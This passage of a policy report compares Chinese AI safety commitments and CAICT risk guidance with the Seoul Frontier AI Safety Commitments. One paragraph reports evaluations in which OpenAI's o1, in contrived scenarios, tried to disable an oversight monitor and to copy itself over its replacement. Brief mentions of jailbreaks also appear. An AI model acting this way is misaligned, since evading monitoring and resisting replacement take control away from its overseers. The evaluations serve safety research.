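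The mistake probably came from press coverage, since CAICT's footnote cites a Chinese news site instead of the system card. When OpenAI released the early versions, Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) reported that medium was the highest level the company had ever given one of its models. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Says Its Latest Models Pose Bioweapons Creation Risk*, citing the Financial Times, reported the same and added that the technology had "meaningfully improved" experts' ability to create bioweapons. The highest rating OpenAI had given so far seems to have been mistaken for the highest rating on its scale.

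The system card also draws distinctions that a company would need to judge the danger. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but did not think it enabled non-experts to create one, because that takes hands-on laboratory skill. In one test, biologists judged answers from a version of o1 without its final safety training to be more accurate than human experts' answers in 75 percent of comparisons. In another, the models mostly failed at practical tasks such as ordering DNA online. OpenAI warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on the models' abilities, since better prompting or further training might bring out more.

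The December card also includes evidence on loss of control. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, put o1 in artificial situations where its instructions strongly pushed it towards a goal its developers did not share. According to OpenAI, o1 tried to switch off what was presented to it as a monitoring system in 5 percent of these tests. In 2 percent of another set, it tried to copy itself over the model due to replace it. Apollo designed the situations to provoke such behaviour, so the rates don't show how o1 acts in normal use. But the tests concern loss of control in the narrow sense, for which CAICT offers no evidence of its own. The card may have come out too late for CAICT to use in its report, which was published the same month.

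CAICT mistakenly exaggerated the danger of one model, but misuse for weapons was still a reasonable risk to list. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with a "high" rating for bioweapons risk, the second-highest level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

### Identify, assess, respond

The practical half of the Risk Governance Report sets out a three-stage cycle for any organisation that supplies AI technology or applications. CAICT takes its guiding principles from the 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI. It wants each company to set up a specialist risk team, train its staff, define their duties and check its outside suppliers.

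In the identification stage, the company looks for possible harms throughout the system's life. CAICT gives detailed advice on endogenous risk. It says a company should scan its data for poisoning, attack its own model with altered inputs, encrypt the model's parameters, trace weaknesses in its software and watch for misuse of its computing power. CAICT devotes only one sentence to derivative risk, which includes weapons. It says companies should study the risks at each level, install systems that detect unusual behaviour, and review the technology throughout development and use.

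The advice on red-teaming is similarly one-sided. CAICT wants a red team to search the code for vulnerabilities and backdoors and to simulate attacks on the model, while a "blue team" defends it. These exercises test whether an attacker can break the system, but CAICT does not ask the red team to test whether the model can explain how to make a weapon. It does recommend drawing on specialist knowledge of the industry where a company will use its model, so a firm with biotechnology customers might bring in a biologist who thinks to test for this.

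Assessment has two parts, analysis and evaluation. In the analysis, the company estimates how much harm a risk could do and how likely that harm is, and assigns the risk a potential loss value. CAICT suggests using probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that estimates the chance and consequences of different failures. It also suggests computer simulations of how the effects of an incident would spread through a social network.

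In the evaluation, the company decides how much risk it can accept and ranks each risk by comparison:

- high priority if the severity is far above the acceptable level;
- medium priority if the two are about equal;
- low priority if the severity is far below the acceptable level.

CAICT gives no rule for a risk that is only somewhat above the acceptable level, and it does not fix the level itself. Laws, industry standards and social ethics may affect the level, as may the company's own abilities and resources, the available safeguards and the state of the economy. A company with weak safeguards could conclude that it should accept less risk because it could not contain an accident, or that it must accept more because it lacks the resources to do better. CAICT tells companies to adjust the standard flexibly and to review their rankings regularly.

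CAICT recommends that companies weigh costs against benefits when deciding how to respond to a risk. A high-priority risk should get its own team and budget. If cheap measures would make the harm less likely or less severe, the company should take them. It can accept and monitor low-priority risks, and insure against risks that would cost a lot of money but do little harm to society. If a high-priority risk would seriously affect a particular use and the company cannot reduce it soon, the company should prefer to avoid it by delaying or cancelling deployment.

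This last piece of advice is the strictest in the report, but it applies only to deployment, so a company could follow it and keep training a more capable version of the same model. In its survey of foreign practice, CAICT describes the Seoul Commitments of May 2024, whose signatories promised to set risk thresholds and pause both development and deployment if the risk was too great. CAICT's own plan leaves out the pause in development.

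After responding, the company measures the remaining risk, compares it with the level it has decided to accept, and judges whether the system is ready for a given use. The Development Report outlines the same three stages and names Baidu and Alibaba Cloud among the companies building such systems. Its examples of a response are encrypting the model's core assets, testing the model's output and filtering malicious content.

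### A weapons risk in the cycle

Suppose a company is preparing to release a chatbot, and a tester finds that it can correct mistakes in someone's plan for growing a dangerous pathogen. The cycle would apply as follows.

The company might never have found the problem if its team had done only what CAICT's red-teaming advice called for, which was to look for backdoors. Finding it took a tester who knew enough biology to ask the question and recognise a good answer, and CAICT leaves it to the company whether to employ one.

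The company must then put a value on the risk. CAICT lists financial losses, reputational harm, legal penalties, and effects on social order and ethics. It doesn't list deaths, but elsewhere it tells companies to consider harm to individuals and society, so a careful analyst would include them. The likelihood is harder to estimate because there have been few cases of biological terrorism. One analyst might argue that even a tiny chance of an epidemic outweighs everything else. Another might reason, as OpenAI did about o1, that experts already know most of what a model could tell them and novices lack the laboratory skills.

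Both analysts could follow the cycle and still rank the risk differently. The cautious one would call it high priority. The other could call it medium, which under CAICT's plan permits a milder response and lighter monitoring. CAICT does not specify what kind of help would decide the ranking, such as advice that lets a non-expert complete a step that previously required an expert.

Even a high ranking would not necessarily stop the release. The company could add a cheap filter that would probably block most questions about pathogens. CAICT recommends filters for false and harmful information in general, along with fine-tuning and outside safety tests, but it sets no failure rate for any of them. The company would therefore have to decide how often the filter may fail, and the remaining risk only has to be acceptable by the company's own standard.

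An open-source release would make the decision harder, because users who download a model can run it without the developer's filter and the developer cannot take it back. CAICT recognised early in the report how quickly misuse spreads through open-source models, but its advice on responding has no separate rule for them.

Misuse for weapons remains at "listed" on the four-step scale because CAICT does not pair it with a test or safeguard aimed at weapons, which "matched" would require. The advice to delay or cancel does not amount to a threshold, because each company chooses its own level and may change it later.

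There are good reasons to write a general plan this way. CAICT was addressing companies of every kind, including many that adapt someone else's model for customer service or factory inspection and will never need a bioweapons test. Methods for measuring dangerous capabilities were also immature in 2024, so any fixed list might soon have been out of date. But a company's own weighing of risks and benefits is especially unreliable when the risk involves weapons, because the company earns the revenue from a release while nearly all the victims of an epidemic would be outsiders. CAICT's request that companies consider social harm reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the company still decides how much that harm counts.

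CAICT knew of firmer frameworks for evaluating risk. In early 2025, when it asked the signatories of the AI Safety Commitments how they evaluated risk, it referred them to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Concordia AI. The Risk Governance Report recommended that the government draw up standards for grading risks, with detailed categories running from endogenous to derivative and specific rules for each. For industry bodies, it proposed a "dynamic sliding scale" for assessing risk, which companies and regulators would adjust as the technology changed.

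## The AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

AIIA launched the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, the same month as CAICT's two risk reports. In six short pledges, 17 companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about risks and carry out safety research. Each company also sets its own "risk baseline", but AIIA did not specify how strict this baseline must be or what should happen when a model fails to meet it. The pledges mention "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, but not weapons or large cyberattacks.

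Some analysts see the pledges as a Chinese counterpart to the Seoul Commitments, which 16 companies from around the world had signed in May. The two texts share much general good practice, but the Chinese text lacks Seoul's central promise to stop developing or deploying a model that is too dangerous.

### The launch and the signatories

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes the commitments as an initiative that AIIA led under the industry ministry's guidance and CAICT announced. Singer names the organisers but not the drafters. According to DigiChina, AIIA published a draft of its 2019 self-discipline convention on 31 May that year and invited comments from members and the public until 30 June. Neither Singer nor Concordia AI mentions a public draft of the 2024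 commitments.

In the preamble to the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the companies describe the pledges as industry self-regulation and adopt them as a code of conduct. They accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text specifies no deadline, inspector or penalty.

The first signatories were:

- the large technology companies Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine;
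- the large-model start-ups 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI;
- the older AI companies 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime;
- China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and the security company 360.

Some of these companies are hard to recognise in English copies of the list, which translate their legal names literally. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research", 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything Technology" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu Technology". ByteDance and China Telecom signed through subsidiaries, and AIIA did not specify whether a subsidiary's commitments extend to the rest of its group.

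Several signatories are better known for facial recognition, speech technology, phone networks or antivirus software than for advanced general models. Their presence probably helps explain why so much of the text concerns ordinary faults and data leaks.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is the most notable company that did not sign. A month after the launch, Singer named it alongside DeepSeek as a developer of reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1. Baichuan Intelligence and ModelBest did not sign either.

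Baichuan, Moonshot and ModelBest did not sign in December, but according to Concordia AI, the heads of all three had raised concerns about AI safety at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Baichuan's head compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. Moonshot's mentioned the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions", and ModelBest's focused on the risks of putting models into robots and into users' hands. The head of Zhipu, which did sign, also spoke. AIIA called the 17 signatories the "first companies to sign", which left room for others to join.

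### Chinese and English wording

CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the July 2025 revision of the commitments, presents the Chinese and English texts side by side. Its English preamble and first five pledges barely differ from the 2024 English version, so its Chinese text is a good guide to what the companies originally promised.

The English and Chinese versions are written for slightly different audiences. In the 2024 English version, the companies call self-discipline key to earning the trust of "the global community", while the Chinese version refers to 社会信任, the trust of society. The Chinese preamble also uses the Party's language of "high-level security" protecting "high-quality development", which sounds more like a management slogan in English. The English title changed from "Safety" in 2024 to "Security and Safety" in 2025,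 although the Chinese title uses *anquan* (安全) in both years.

### Safety teams and the risk baseline

Under the first pledge, a company appoints a leader responsible for AI safety and a specialist team to assess risks. It sets risk baselines, manages risk throughout development and deployment, and writes down how it will identify and deal with problems. It also takes "appropriate" safety measures when it releases open-source models.

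A company could easily show that it has a team by publishing who leads it, how many people work on it and what powers they have. However, AIIA did not require that the team be able to delay a release or be independent of the people selling the product, so a company could meet this commitment by appointing two people to write reports that nobody has to act on.

The open-source clause matters because several signatories, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release open-source models. The Chinese wording calls for corresponding measures "when open-sourcing" (开源时), so the company has to think about safety before it loses control of the model. But AIIA did not describe a suitable measure, so a developer could say it had kept the promise either by testing whether users can strip out the model's safety training or just by adding a licence that forbids misuse.

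The risk baseline is the closest the pledges come to a limit on risk. In English, companies promise to set "realistic" baselines, which suggests a level they can achieve. The Chinese, 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, means baselines that fit actual needs, which suggests a level suited to their circumstances. Neither version specifies whether those needs are the company's, its customers' or the public's.

A baseline (基线) is usually a minimum standard. In cybersecurity, it is the set of protections that every system should have. CAICT's Risk Governance Report uses the term similarly when it describes a Singaporean toolkit with which developers test models against risk baselines. For the Seoul Commitments, the report uses a stronger term, "risk threshold" (风险阈值). CAICT published the report in the month AIIA launched the pledges, so the organisers had that term available.

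Suppose a company's baseline is that its chatbot must refuse 95 percent of a fixed set of harmful requests. A new model that refuses 96 percent would pass, even if it were far better than its predecessor at helping someone grow a dangerous pathogen. The baseline measures how often the safeguard works, but not how much harm a failure could do. A capability threshold would require the company to add safeguards once the model could give that kind of help.

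The text allows a careful company to define its baseline by capability too, but it also allows a company to choose a level that its products already meet. The best evidence of a serious baseline would be a dated document, published before the company tests the model, with the results added afterwards. AIIA did not ask companies to publish their baselines or keep them the same across models.

### Testing, data and infrastructure

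In the second pledge, a company promises to have specialists red-team its models before each release or update. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.

These are mostly ordinary commercial uses. The companies did not promise to test whether a model could help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. In the Chinese text, the tests are meant to improve the model's effectiveness (效果) as well as its safety and reliability, so a company that measured how often its model misreads a contract would roughly keep its promise. Singer writes that an earlier DeepSeek model was easy to jailbreak and reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine. A red team might look for that kind of failure, but the pledge lets each company choose which harms to test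 for.

Dated test reports would show that a company had kept this promise, especially if they listed the harms that testers tried to provoke, the failure rate and the problems fixed before release. But the company is free to use its own staff, keep the results private and release the model however badly the tests go. AIIA also left "update" undefined. Developers can change a chatbot every week, and few would run a full red-team exercise for each small adjustment.

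In the third pledge, on data protection, companies promise to detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and restrict access to trade secrets, private information and files that users upload. An auditor could check the access restrictions by inspecting access records and trying to make a model reveal one customer's files to another. In the Chinese text, the sentence on protected data also says that the model must not illegally reveal that data. The English version translates this as a promise to "prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models", which reads like a broader promise to block harmful answers.

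The fourth pledge covers infrastructure. Companies promise to monitor their hardware and software, run regular penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and report the weaknesses they find. They also promise an emergency plan that assigns responsibilities and leads to improvements after an incident. Test records and repair dates would be good evidence that a company is keeping these promises, but AIIA did not specify how often to test or who should receive the reports. The emergency plan also covers only infrastructure, so a company must prepare for a break-in but not for discovering that a released model is giving dangerous help and needs to be taken offline.

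### Disclosure and "uncontrollable elements"

The fifth pledge is the easiest for outsiders to check because they can read what companies disclose. Companies promise to disclose their safety measures, explain what a model can do and what its limits are, and warn the public of potential risks. The warning can appear in a model's documentation, in a service agreement or elsewhere. A detailed system card would meet this promise, but a paragraph in the terms of service might too. Companies do not have to publish test results or report incidents.

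The sixth pledge is the only one that uses the word "frontier". Companies promise to advance "frontier safety and security research", share their findings and build AI that helps with society's most pressing challenges. They also promise to assess new applications, particularly embodied intelligence and agents based on large models, for risks such as bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements".

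Agents and robots are sensible places to look for control problems, because an agent may take many steps without asking permission and a robot can injure someone before an operator can stop it. AIIA did not define "uncontrollable elements," which could mean anything from a jammed robot arm to an agent that resists being shut down. The phrase comes after bias and discrimination, which does not suggest that AIIA had a catastrophe in mind. CAICT had also used "loss of control" for ordinary malfunctions.

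On a generous reading, loss of control reaches the second step on the four-step scale, "listed", because the companies name uncontrollable behaviour as a possible risk. It does not reach the third because they promise only to study new applications, and the commitments include no test of whether a particular model could evade human control. Misuse for weapons and large cyberattacks does not reach even the first step, although CAICT had listed weapons in both of its reports that month.

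It is also unclear what would count as keeping this promise. A company could publish experiments on whether its agents obey an instruction to stop, which would be useful evidence, but a paper on reducing a warehouse robot's errors might count equally well.

Concordia AI considered the sixth pledge notably aligned with international priorities. The pledge's heading supports this view better than its details do. In the Chinese pledge, "frontier" describes new uses of AI, whereas in the Seoul Commitments it describes the most capable general-purpose models. The July 2025 revision of the pledge no longer mentions uncontrollable elements.

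### How the Seoul Commitments work

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the 16 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. Singer reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit and cautions that the absence of other Chinese companies did not necessarily mean they were uninterested.

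The full text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight numbered commitments. The first four set out a procedure for severe risks:

1. The company assesses risks before it deploys a model and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitors how close a model is to crossing them.
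3. It explains which safeguards it will use to keep risks below the thresholds.
4. It continues to develop or deploy the model only if the remaining risk would stay below them. In the extreme, it does neither.

Companies must explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Under the text, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

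The Seoul text has gaps too. Companies set their own thresholds, with input from governments and other trusted parties only "as appropriate". The text refers to "severe risks" without naming biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control, and leaves signatories to tie particular dangers to thresholds in their own frameworks. A company may also change its approach as the science develops, if it tells the public why.

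Still, the procedure would make a difference. If a Seoul signatory with a threshold for cyberattacks found that its new model could discover unknown weaknesses in power-grid software and write working attacks on them, it would add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. If that risk still exceeded the threshold, the company would be committed to not deploying the model or developing it further.

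A company that had signed only the AIIA pledges would also test the model before release, but its testers might not look for this ability. If they found it, the company would follow its own procedures and compare the model with a baseline it had chosen. It could then mention "potential risks" in its service agreement and release the model without clearly breaking any of the six pledges.

### Clause by clause

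| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The most capable general-purpose models | AI models generally, with special attention to large ones |
| Limit on risk | Thresholds for severe risks, with reasons and examples | A risk baseline that each company sets |
| If a model exceeds the limit | No further development or deployment unless safeguards bring the risk down | No stated consequence |
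| Published plan | A safety framework by February 2025 | Disclosure of safety measures, with no deadline |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | By specialists before release or update, with no harms named |
| Outside evaluation | Companies consider outside results as appropriate, and explain what part outsiders play, if any | No mention |
| Accountability | Assigned roles, sufficient resources and continuous review | A responsible leader and a specialist team |
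| Role of government | Input on thresholds and access to confidential details, as appropriate | No mention |
| Model weights | Protection against outside theft and insiders | No specific mention, but general infrastructure security |
| Open-source release | No mention | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Training and user data | No mention | Checks for poisoning, encryption and access controls |

The AIIA and Seoul commitments are most alike on accountability, since both ask companies to assign people and responsibilities. The AIIA commitments are slightly more specific, asking for a particular leader. Staff at a Seoul signatory are responsible for keeping risks below published thresholds, but the AIIA commitments set no such standard for the leader.

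The Chinese text does not mention government, but this matters less than it seems to because the filing rules already give Chinese regulators access to public chatbots before release. That review mainly covers content, so it does not make up for the lack of a promise to seek outside evaluation of severe risks.

The Chinese pledges on infrastructure would make it harder to steal a model's weights (its parameters), but they do not specifically mention weights or employees who might steal them. This omission matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese commitments also do not include rewarding outsiders for reporting weaknesses or helping users recognise AI-generated content.

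The Chinese text is stronger on everyday security. It includes promises about data poisoning and encrypting customers' uploaded files, which the Seoul commitments lack. These promises address harms that are much more common than catastrophes, and they are easier to audit than a company's estimate of catastrophic risk.

The advantage on open-source models is less clear. Publishing a model's weights arguably counts as deploying it, in which case a Seoul signatory could not openly release a model whose risk remained above its threshold, while a company that had signed only the Chinese text could still release such a model with "appropriate" measures.

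### Singer's case for convergence

Singer published his article in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released the reasoning model that made the company famous. He argued that leading American and Chinese developers had quietly reached a "surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards. He saw the similar promises and sometimes identical language as good reasons to think that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese pledges.

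Some passages support him. The Chinese companies promise to provide information about a model's "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations", and the Seoul signatories promise to report capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate use. Both texts also link safety research with a promise to use AI on society's great challenges.

Most of these close matches come from an introductory paragraph of the Seoul text, in which companies affirm "current best practices". The paragraph goes from red-teaming through cybersecurity to disclosure, research and social benefit, and the Chinese pledges follow roughly the same order. The first Chinese pledge also resembles some of the numbered Seoul commitments because it includes risk management throughout a model's life and assigned responsibilities. But the Chinese pledges omit the numbered commitments on thresholds and on what to do when a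 model crosses them.

Some of the shared language also predates the Seoul Commitments. The UK government described them as building on earlier promises, including those American companies had made to the White House. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which were meant to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, already covered disclosure and research on societal risks. Similar wording in the Chinese text could therefore come from either the White House or the Seoul commitments.

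Other evidence makes a link with the Seoul commitments likely. CAICT's Risk Governance Report covers them, and Zhipu signed both sets. But if the drafters worked from the Seoul commitments, they presumably left out their central promise knowingly, which weakens the case for convergence on the most serious risks.

Singer overstates the similarity in two places. He writes that both texts commit signatories to red-teaming "to identify severe threats", but the Chinese pledge does not mention severe threats. He also writes that both commit signatories to transparency towards governments and the public, but the Chinese text refers only to stakeholders and the public.

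He acknowledges that the main difference is the Seoul Commitments' fundamental focus on red lines for frontier risks, while the Chinese text has more on data, infrastructure and open source. He suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive when Beijing was relying on AI for economic growth and wanted to reassure companies after its earlier crackdown on the technology industry. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the signatories were a varied group, and many of them may have little use for a bioweapons threshold. Red lines did have support among Chinese experts. When the governments announced the Seoul text, the Beijing researcher Zeng Yi called risk thresholds for human control part of the "cores" of frontier safety.

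Singer also argues that China often prepares to join an international effort by first launching a domestic project framed in the Party's own language. In October 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. On this view, the AIIA pledges might have been a first step towards signing the Seoul commitments.

Singer adds that the industry ministry's backing gives the pledges particular weight, and that AIIA's working groups and earlier self-discipline convention laid the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If this happened again, a vague promise in 2024 could later become a firmer rule. But he does not trace particular clauses from the convention into those rules, so it is hard to judge how much AIIA contributed.

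His hope that more Chinese companies would soon sign the Seoul commitments was partly met. On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the UK government added MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of signatories, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek were not among the additions.

In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which Singer co-wrote, again described the Chinese pledges as closely mirroring Seoul's, but noted that no Chinese signatory of Seoul had fulfilled its commitments. The two texts still differ in what they require of a company with a dangerous model. By February 2025, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had promised under Seoul to set thresholds and stop if they could not keep risks below them, while the other 14 companies on AIIA's first list had promised only to set a baseline.

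## Company disclosures and the revised commitments of July 2025

In July 2025, CAICT published 43 safety practices from 18 companies, but the descriptions are too general to show how any one company limits the danger of its models. The same month, it launched the Commitments Framework, a revision of the AI Safety Commitments. The revision adds a promise to prevent the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios" and drops the only mention of uncontrollable behaviour. The Framework has no company signatures, so a later claim that DeepSeek was absent from it is misleading.

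### CnAISDA and CAICT's place in it

The Commitments Framework came out under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as China's self-proclaimed counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry.

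Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its website is only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions. They saw few signs that it would test models or supervise companies at home.

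Its relationship with the government was unclear at first. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and its most prominent advocate, wrote that it had government support. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who runs an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, became the first official to confirm this publicly, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai. In October, AI Frontiers still called the relationship ambiguous.

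CAICT is one of several members, but it runs AIIA's secretariat, which links it directly to the companies that signed the 2024 pledges. Wei Kai, the head of its AI institute, appears among the leaders on CnAISDA's website. CAICT also led the work on the revised commitments. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, launched them with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID on 26 July, at a conference session that CnAISDA hosted, according to a CAICT article that the news site Secrss reposted.

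CnAISDA was more willing than AIIA to discuss catastrophe. In a document from the Paris event, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese, it called for international cooperation to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version is weaker, calling for early warning (预警) about such systems without mentioning thresholds. Both versions list catastrophic risk, the second step on the four-step scale, but neither specifies a threshold.

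### The 43 practices

CAICT began collecting examples of how companies were carrying out the AI Safety Commitments in March 2025, according to Concordia AI. It published them that summer on a new website run jointly with AIIA. The site also listed five new signatories, bringing the total to 22: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is among China's best-known developers of large models.

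In its January 2026 report on safety governance, CAICT writes that 18 companies disclosed practices in July 2025. The practices are grouped under the six headings of the 2024 pledges. If all 18 companies were signatories, the other four signatories disclosed nothing in that round.

It is unclear whether each of the 43 practices came from a single company. CAICT calls them "typical practices" (典型实践) of companies, while Concordia AI calls them "common practices". If each came from one company and fell under one heading, no more than five of the 18 companies could have covered all six headings. If they summarize what several companies do, the total reveals little about any particular company.

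CAICT lists some of the things that companies disclosed:

- how they organise their safety teams;
- their plans for managing risk;
- their risk baselines;
- their methods of red-teaming;
- their arrangements for emergencies.

These subjects are sensible, but they concern methods more than results. For example, a company might disclose that its testers use role play to get past a chatbot's filters, but not how often they succeed.

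Neither CAICT's report nor Concordia AI's account gives the level of any baseline, though the baselines could have been the most valuable part. Neither mentions any dangerous capability, test result or threshold among the disclosures. Concordia AI found the summaries relatively generic, without detailed insight into individual companies' practices. This criticism carries some weight because Concordia AI works with CAICT.

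CAICT's January 2026 report gives more detail on several signatories but does not link their practices to the July disclosures. Alibaba manages risk throughout a product's life and sets out compliance requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on the risks of AI infrastructure and of providing and using AI services. These measures could help staff know what to check, but CAICT does not describe any risk that would require either company to hold back a product.

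The technical examples are more specific. iFlytek audits the code of its model-training platform and the interfaces people use to access its models. It also runs simulated attacks to find flaws such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects ordinary text. Tencent's Zhuque Lab developed AI Infra Guard, a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software components for vulnerabilities. These measures could make it harder to break into a company's systems and steal a model, but they do not test what a thief could do with the stolen model.

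Ant Group's examples come closest to measuring behaviour. For its Zhixiaobao assistant, Ant built a "safety fence" that analyses the topic, intent and emotion of what users write. A separate Ant system for detecting AI face-swapping was at least 98 percent accurate on several sets of test data. That figure measures how well Ant can spot fakes, not whether its own models could help someone cause serious harm.

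None of these examples mentions a weapons-related capability or a threshold for stopping development. Elsewhere in the report, CAICT recommends that companies set criteria for acceptable frontier risk, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as its example. The report is largely about Chinese practice, so CAICT would presumably have mentioned a similar policy if a Chinese signatory had disclosed one in July.

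There is also little evidence that anyone outside the companies checked the disclosures. CAICT proposes future testing, through controlled trials or work with third parties, to ensure that what companies disclose is true and effective. It cites a programme in Singapore in which companies from several countries put their AI systems through tests under a common framework, and the organisers published a report. Until similar testing happens in China, the 43 practices are best read as companies' own descriptions of their work.

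### How the revised text differs

The Commitments Framework keeps the first five pledges, apart from small changes in the English. The important differences are in who makes the pledges and in the content of the last two.

| Subject | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promises | The companies that sign | Members of CnAISDA, led by CAICT |
| Company signatures | 17 on the first list | None |
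| Heading of the sixth pledge | Advance frontier safety research | The same, plus preventing risks "in frontier fields" |
| Agents and robots | Assess potential bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" | No mention |
| Misuse | No mention | Assess the risk of abuse in frontier fields and prevent it in "high-risk scenarios" |
| Research | Share findings and help with society's "most pressing challenges" | Nearly the same, without "most" |
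| International cooperation | No mention | Join global discussions and share experience of identifying, assessing and controlling risks |
| Public education | No mention | Improve AI literacy and skills, and help close the "intelligence divide" |

The 2025 document is harder to interpret because "we" now means members of a network of research institutions, whereas in 2024 it meant companies promising to control their own products. The pledges still concern safety teams "within the enterprise" and tests before a model's release. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models and could apply the pledges to itself, but Tsinghua cannot promise that Alibaba will test its next model. For companies, the revised text is effectively a recommendation until they adopt it.

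A company could easily keep the seventh pledge by attending an international conference, giving a talk on its safety work and running a training course for the public. It could also do something more valuable, such as warning other developers about a new way around its safeguards, but the pledge does not require companies to report incidents or share details of failed tests. The English version refers to the "global" intelligence divide, but the Chinese omits "global", so helping people within China would also satisfy it.

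The sixth pledge is more relevant to frontier risk, but its wording is vague. In the article announcing the revision, CAICT wrote that it had added the prevention of risks from "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能), but the wording in the pledge itself is risks in "frontier fields" (前沿领域). "Frontier AI" usually refers to the most capable models, while a frontier field could be any new area of science or use. A company could therefore study the abuse of a small model in a new kind of financial service and say it was following the pledge.

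"High-risk scenarios" (高危场景) is also unclear. In its January 2026 report, CAICT uses the same Chinese phrase for coal mining and the real-time control of power grids, where it worries that a model will make mistakes. It also calls chemistry and biology high-risk fields (高危领域) when discussing tests for hidden dangerous abilities. "High-risk" may therefore refer to industrial accidents or to weapons.

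The pledge does not name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it concerns abuse (滥用), which makes it more plausible that the pledge covers them. Remarks at the launch session by Yu, who heads the institute leading the revision, support this reading. According to Concordia AI, he warned explicitly that people could misuse advanced AI for such weapons.

Concordia AI judged that the revision puts slightly more focus on frontier safety but avoids defining the risks, which seems right. Severe misuse falls just short of "listed", the second step on the scale, because the text mentions abuse in dangerous settings but not mass-casualty weapons or large cyberattacks. Loss of control reached the second step in 2024 on a generous reading, but is no longer on the scale.

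### From control to misuse

The new emphasis on misuse brings the pledges closer to CAICT's research. CAICT's December 2024 reports listed weapons misuse as a danger to all humanity, but mostly repeated other people's warnings about loss of control. Seven months later, CAICT was promoting pledges that mention misuse but not control. The same priorities could have led to the revision, although CAICT's announcement mentions only the additions and does not explain why the earlier phrase was removed.

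Two other explanations are possible, though there is no direct evidence for either. The 2024 clause was awkward because it put discrimination and uncontrollable behaviour together and applied both to agents and robots. Someone may have wanted a shorter clause that would not date as products changed. The government also wanted businesses to use these products. In August 2025, a month after the launch, the State Council published a plan to spread AI throughout the economy and society. A pledge that singled out agents as potentially uncontrollable might have seemed unhelpful.

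The deletion is weak evidence that Chinese experts had stopped worrying about control. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang argued that humans should always control AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo in April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Just before the conference, three people closely connected with CnAISDA signed a statement with foreign scientists: Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. The signatories warned that future systems may deceive people and escape their control.

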